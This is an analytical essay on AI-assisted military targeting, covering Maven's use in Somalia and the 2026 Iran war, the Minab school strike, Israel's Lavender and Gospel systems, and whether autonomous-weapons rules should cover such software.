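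During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts the case and also examines Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. It found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm there, and reports that harm increased. This doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it, and President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year.

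### What 2,000 targets in 96 hours means

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

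The most quoted figure comes from a lawsuit about air pollution. *Trump's DOJ defends Musk's 'Colossus' data center* (The Independent, 2026) explains that the civil rights group NAACP had sued Elon Musk's company xAI over 57 gas turbines that power a data centre in Mississippi. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case on national security grounds. In a sworn statement supporting the request, Stanley wrote that a government version of xAI's Grok model, used within Maven, had enabled American forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours (quoted in Common Dreams).

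Two thousand targets in 96 hours is an average of one about every 173 seconds. On the first day of the war, the average was one every 86 seconds.

Neither figure measures how long anyone spent on a target, because many people worked at once. If checking each target took six hours, staff could have kept up that pace by working on about 125 targets at once, which a large headquarters could do. Staff had also chosen many of the early targets before the war began. Some targets could have had weeks of study and others a few minutes without changing the average interval between strikes.

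The number of people matters more, but it isn't public. Twenty people working 12 hours a day for four days would have had 960 hours between them, or about 29 minutes of one person's time per target. Two thousand people would have had 48 hours per target. To find out what happened, an auditor would need records of who opened each target's file, what they looked at and for how long.

Stanley's declaration is also weak evidence about Grok. It was meant to show that xAI was too important to lose its power supply, and the quoted passage has no account of what the model did. According to The Decoder, Grok was one of four AI models supporting critical operations on classified networks, and CSIS wrote that Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language features until then. Stanley may be crediting Grok with the output of the whole platform and the staff using it.

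Several former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the software had largely done what its designers intended, but they think the staff couldn't keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By late November, nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

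### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* in The Straits Times. Iranian state media put the death toll at at least 168.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the missile hit the school building it was aimed at and had not strayed from the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. The mission blamed a reckless failure to verify the target. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S.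 Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have argued its case more convincingly. The Trump administration rejected the report.

The Pentagon's own findings are known only through leaks. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. In October the Pentagon still hadn't published them, and its leaders planned to wait at least until after the midterm elections. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises a Bloomberg account in which more than two dozen current and former officials described the failures.

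By their account, the error began years before anyone used Maven to plan the attack. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval unit of the Revolutionary Guard, and the main American intelligence database still listed it as a military site. By 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. Some analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. Staff then entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

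If the officials are right, an AI-enabled system was involved in the strike. No investigator has established that AI chose the school by itself or made the original mistake, a distinction that The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* also draws. It isn't public whether the recommendation came from image recognition, a language model or an ordinary ranking of database entries. In March, sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had blamed people rather than AI. The later account is compatible with that, since the officials complain that people relied on the software too much.

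Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it's unclear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This differs from the automation bias in most experiments, because staff seem to have relied on a check that the software wasn't performing. Palantir has since reportedly added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. Software is well suited to comparing an old database entry with a recent picture, so the same kind of technology might have saved the school.

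Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, who could have caught the mistake, by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist from these teams reviewed the site, and no rule required such a review. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack had shortened the time for finalising targets. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, pointed out that a rush to hit pre-planned targets is harder to excuse than a rush to respond to an attack. A school building stays in place, so the military could have spent another week checking with little disadvantage unless the whole war had to start that day.

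*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. The comparison supports blaming the institution, because bad intelligence and poor checking led to civilian deaths long before the Pentagon fought at this pace. Speed still made things worse, because a headquarters that strikes 1,000 targets in a day needs an extremely low error rate to avoid a disaster. If one target entry in 500 were badly wrong, it would make two such mistaken strikes every day.

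### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed accounts of how officers approve software's recommendations come from Israel and concern two systems, the Gospel and Lavender. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The army built both systems itself, so the accounts are evidence about approval practice but not about any company's product.

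In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. They said that early in the war in Gaza, the Lavender software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army had broadly approved the use of its lists after a sample suggested they were about 90 percent accurate. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

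At that speed, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five 40-hour weeks. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 names would have been marked wrongly. Officers were formally in the loop for every decision, and their check that the target was a man would catch cases in which, say, a militant's wife was using his phone. It wouldn't catch a male police officer or aid worker whose pattern of calls resembled a militant's.

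The army denied the central claim. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its tools only assist analysts, who must examine each target independently. Part of the dispute is about what "select" means, because a program can produce the list that officers work through without "selecting" targets in the army's sense. Whether analysts examine each target independently is a question of fact, and the two accounts of normal practice can't both be true.

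The officers were anonymous, and six people are too few to represent a whole army. However, they were describing their own conduct, and in unflattering terms. The Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's experiment were more wary of software than of human intelligence officers, which suggests that a 20-second approval has more to do with orders and workload than with soldiers' natural trust in computers. Approval logs could resolve this, but the army hasn't published them.

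### Whether rules on autonomous weapons should cover this software

Maven doesn't fire weapons, and a person orders each strike, so it seems to fall outside both the American directive and the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Neither the Pentagon's senior review nor the ICRC's proposed treaty would have applied to the strike on Minab. These rules apply even less to border towers, which don't support attacks.

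A loitering munition that picks out a single rocket launcher therefore needs the senior review, while software that helps propose a thousand targets for a single day does not, although a mistake in it can do far more damage. The exclusion also depends on a person making the decision, and an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that someone is male meets that condition only formally. The problem may grow if AI starts to initiate actions that people only monitor, as the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting manual predicts. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as such tools become normal, armies risk giving up human consideration for speed.

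Critics of a wider definition can reply that almost any software affects targeting. A digital map, a search engine and a spreadsheet of coordinates all help an officer choose what to attack. A treaty that covered them would be impossible to police and harder to negotiate, when states already can't agree on rules for weapons that choose their own targets. Existing law already applies to the people who approve strikes, and the UN mission concluded without a rule on AI that someone had failed to verify the school.

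The critics also draw a practical argument from Minab. The analysts' warning got lost between two systems that weren't connected, and Maven is meant to connect such systems. Rules that discouraged armies from buying this kind of software could cause more warnings to be lost.

On balance, it makes more sense to write separate rules for targeting software than to call it a weapon. Britain's JSP 936 already takes this approach with software such as the army's Asgard. States could also use Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires legal reviews of any new "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons. A government could reasonably put a system like Maven in that category.

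Such rules could be modest. Software could show the date of the newest image of a target beside the approval button and record how long the approver looked. It could also block a pre-planned target if nobody had checked recent imagery. Targeting staff in the Minab case had used satellite pictures that were seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by NDTV. A one-year limit would have held up the file until someone looked at a newer picture, which would have shown the football pitch.
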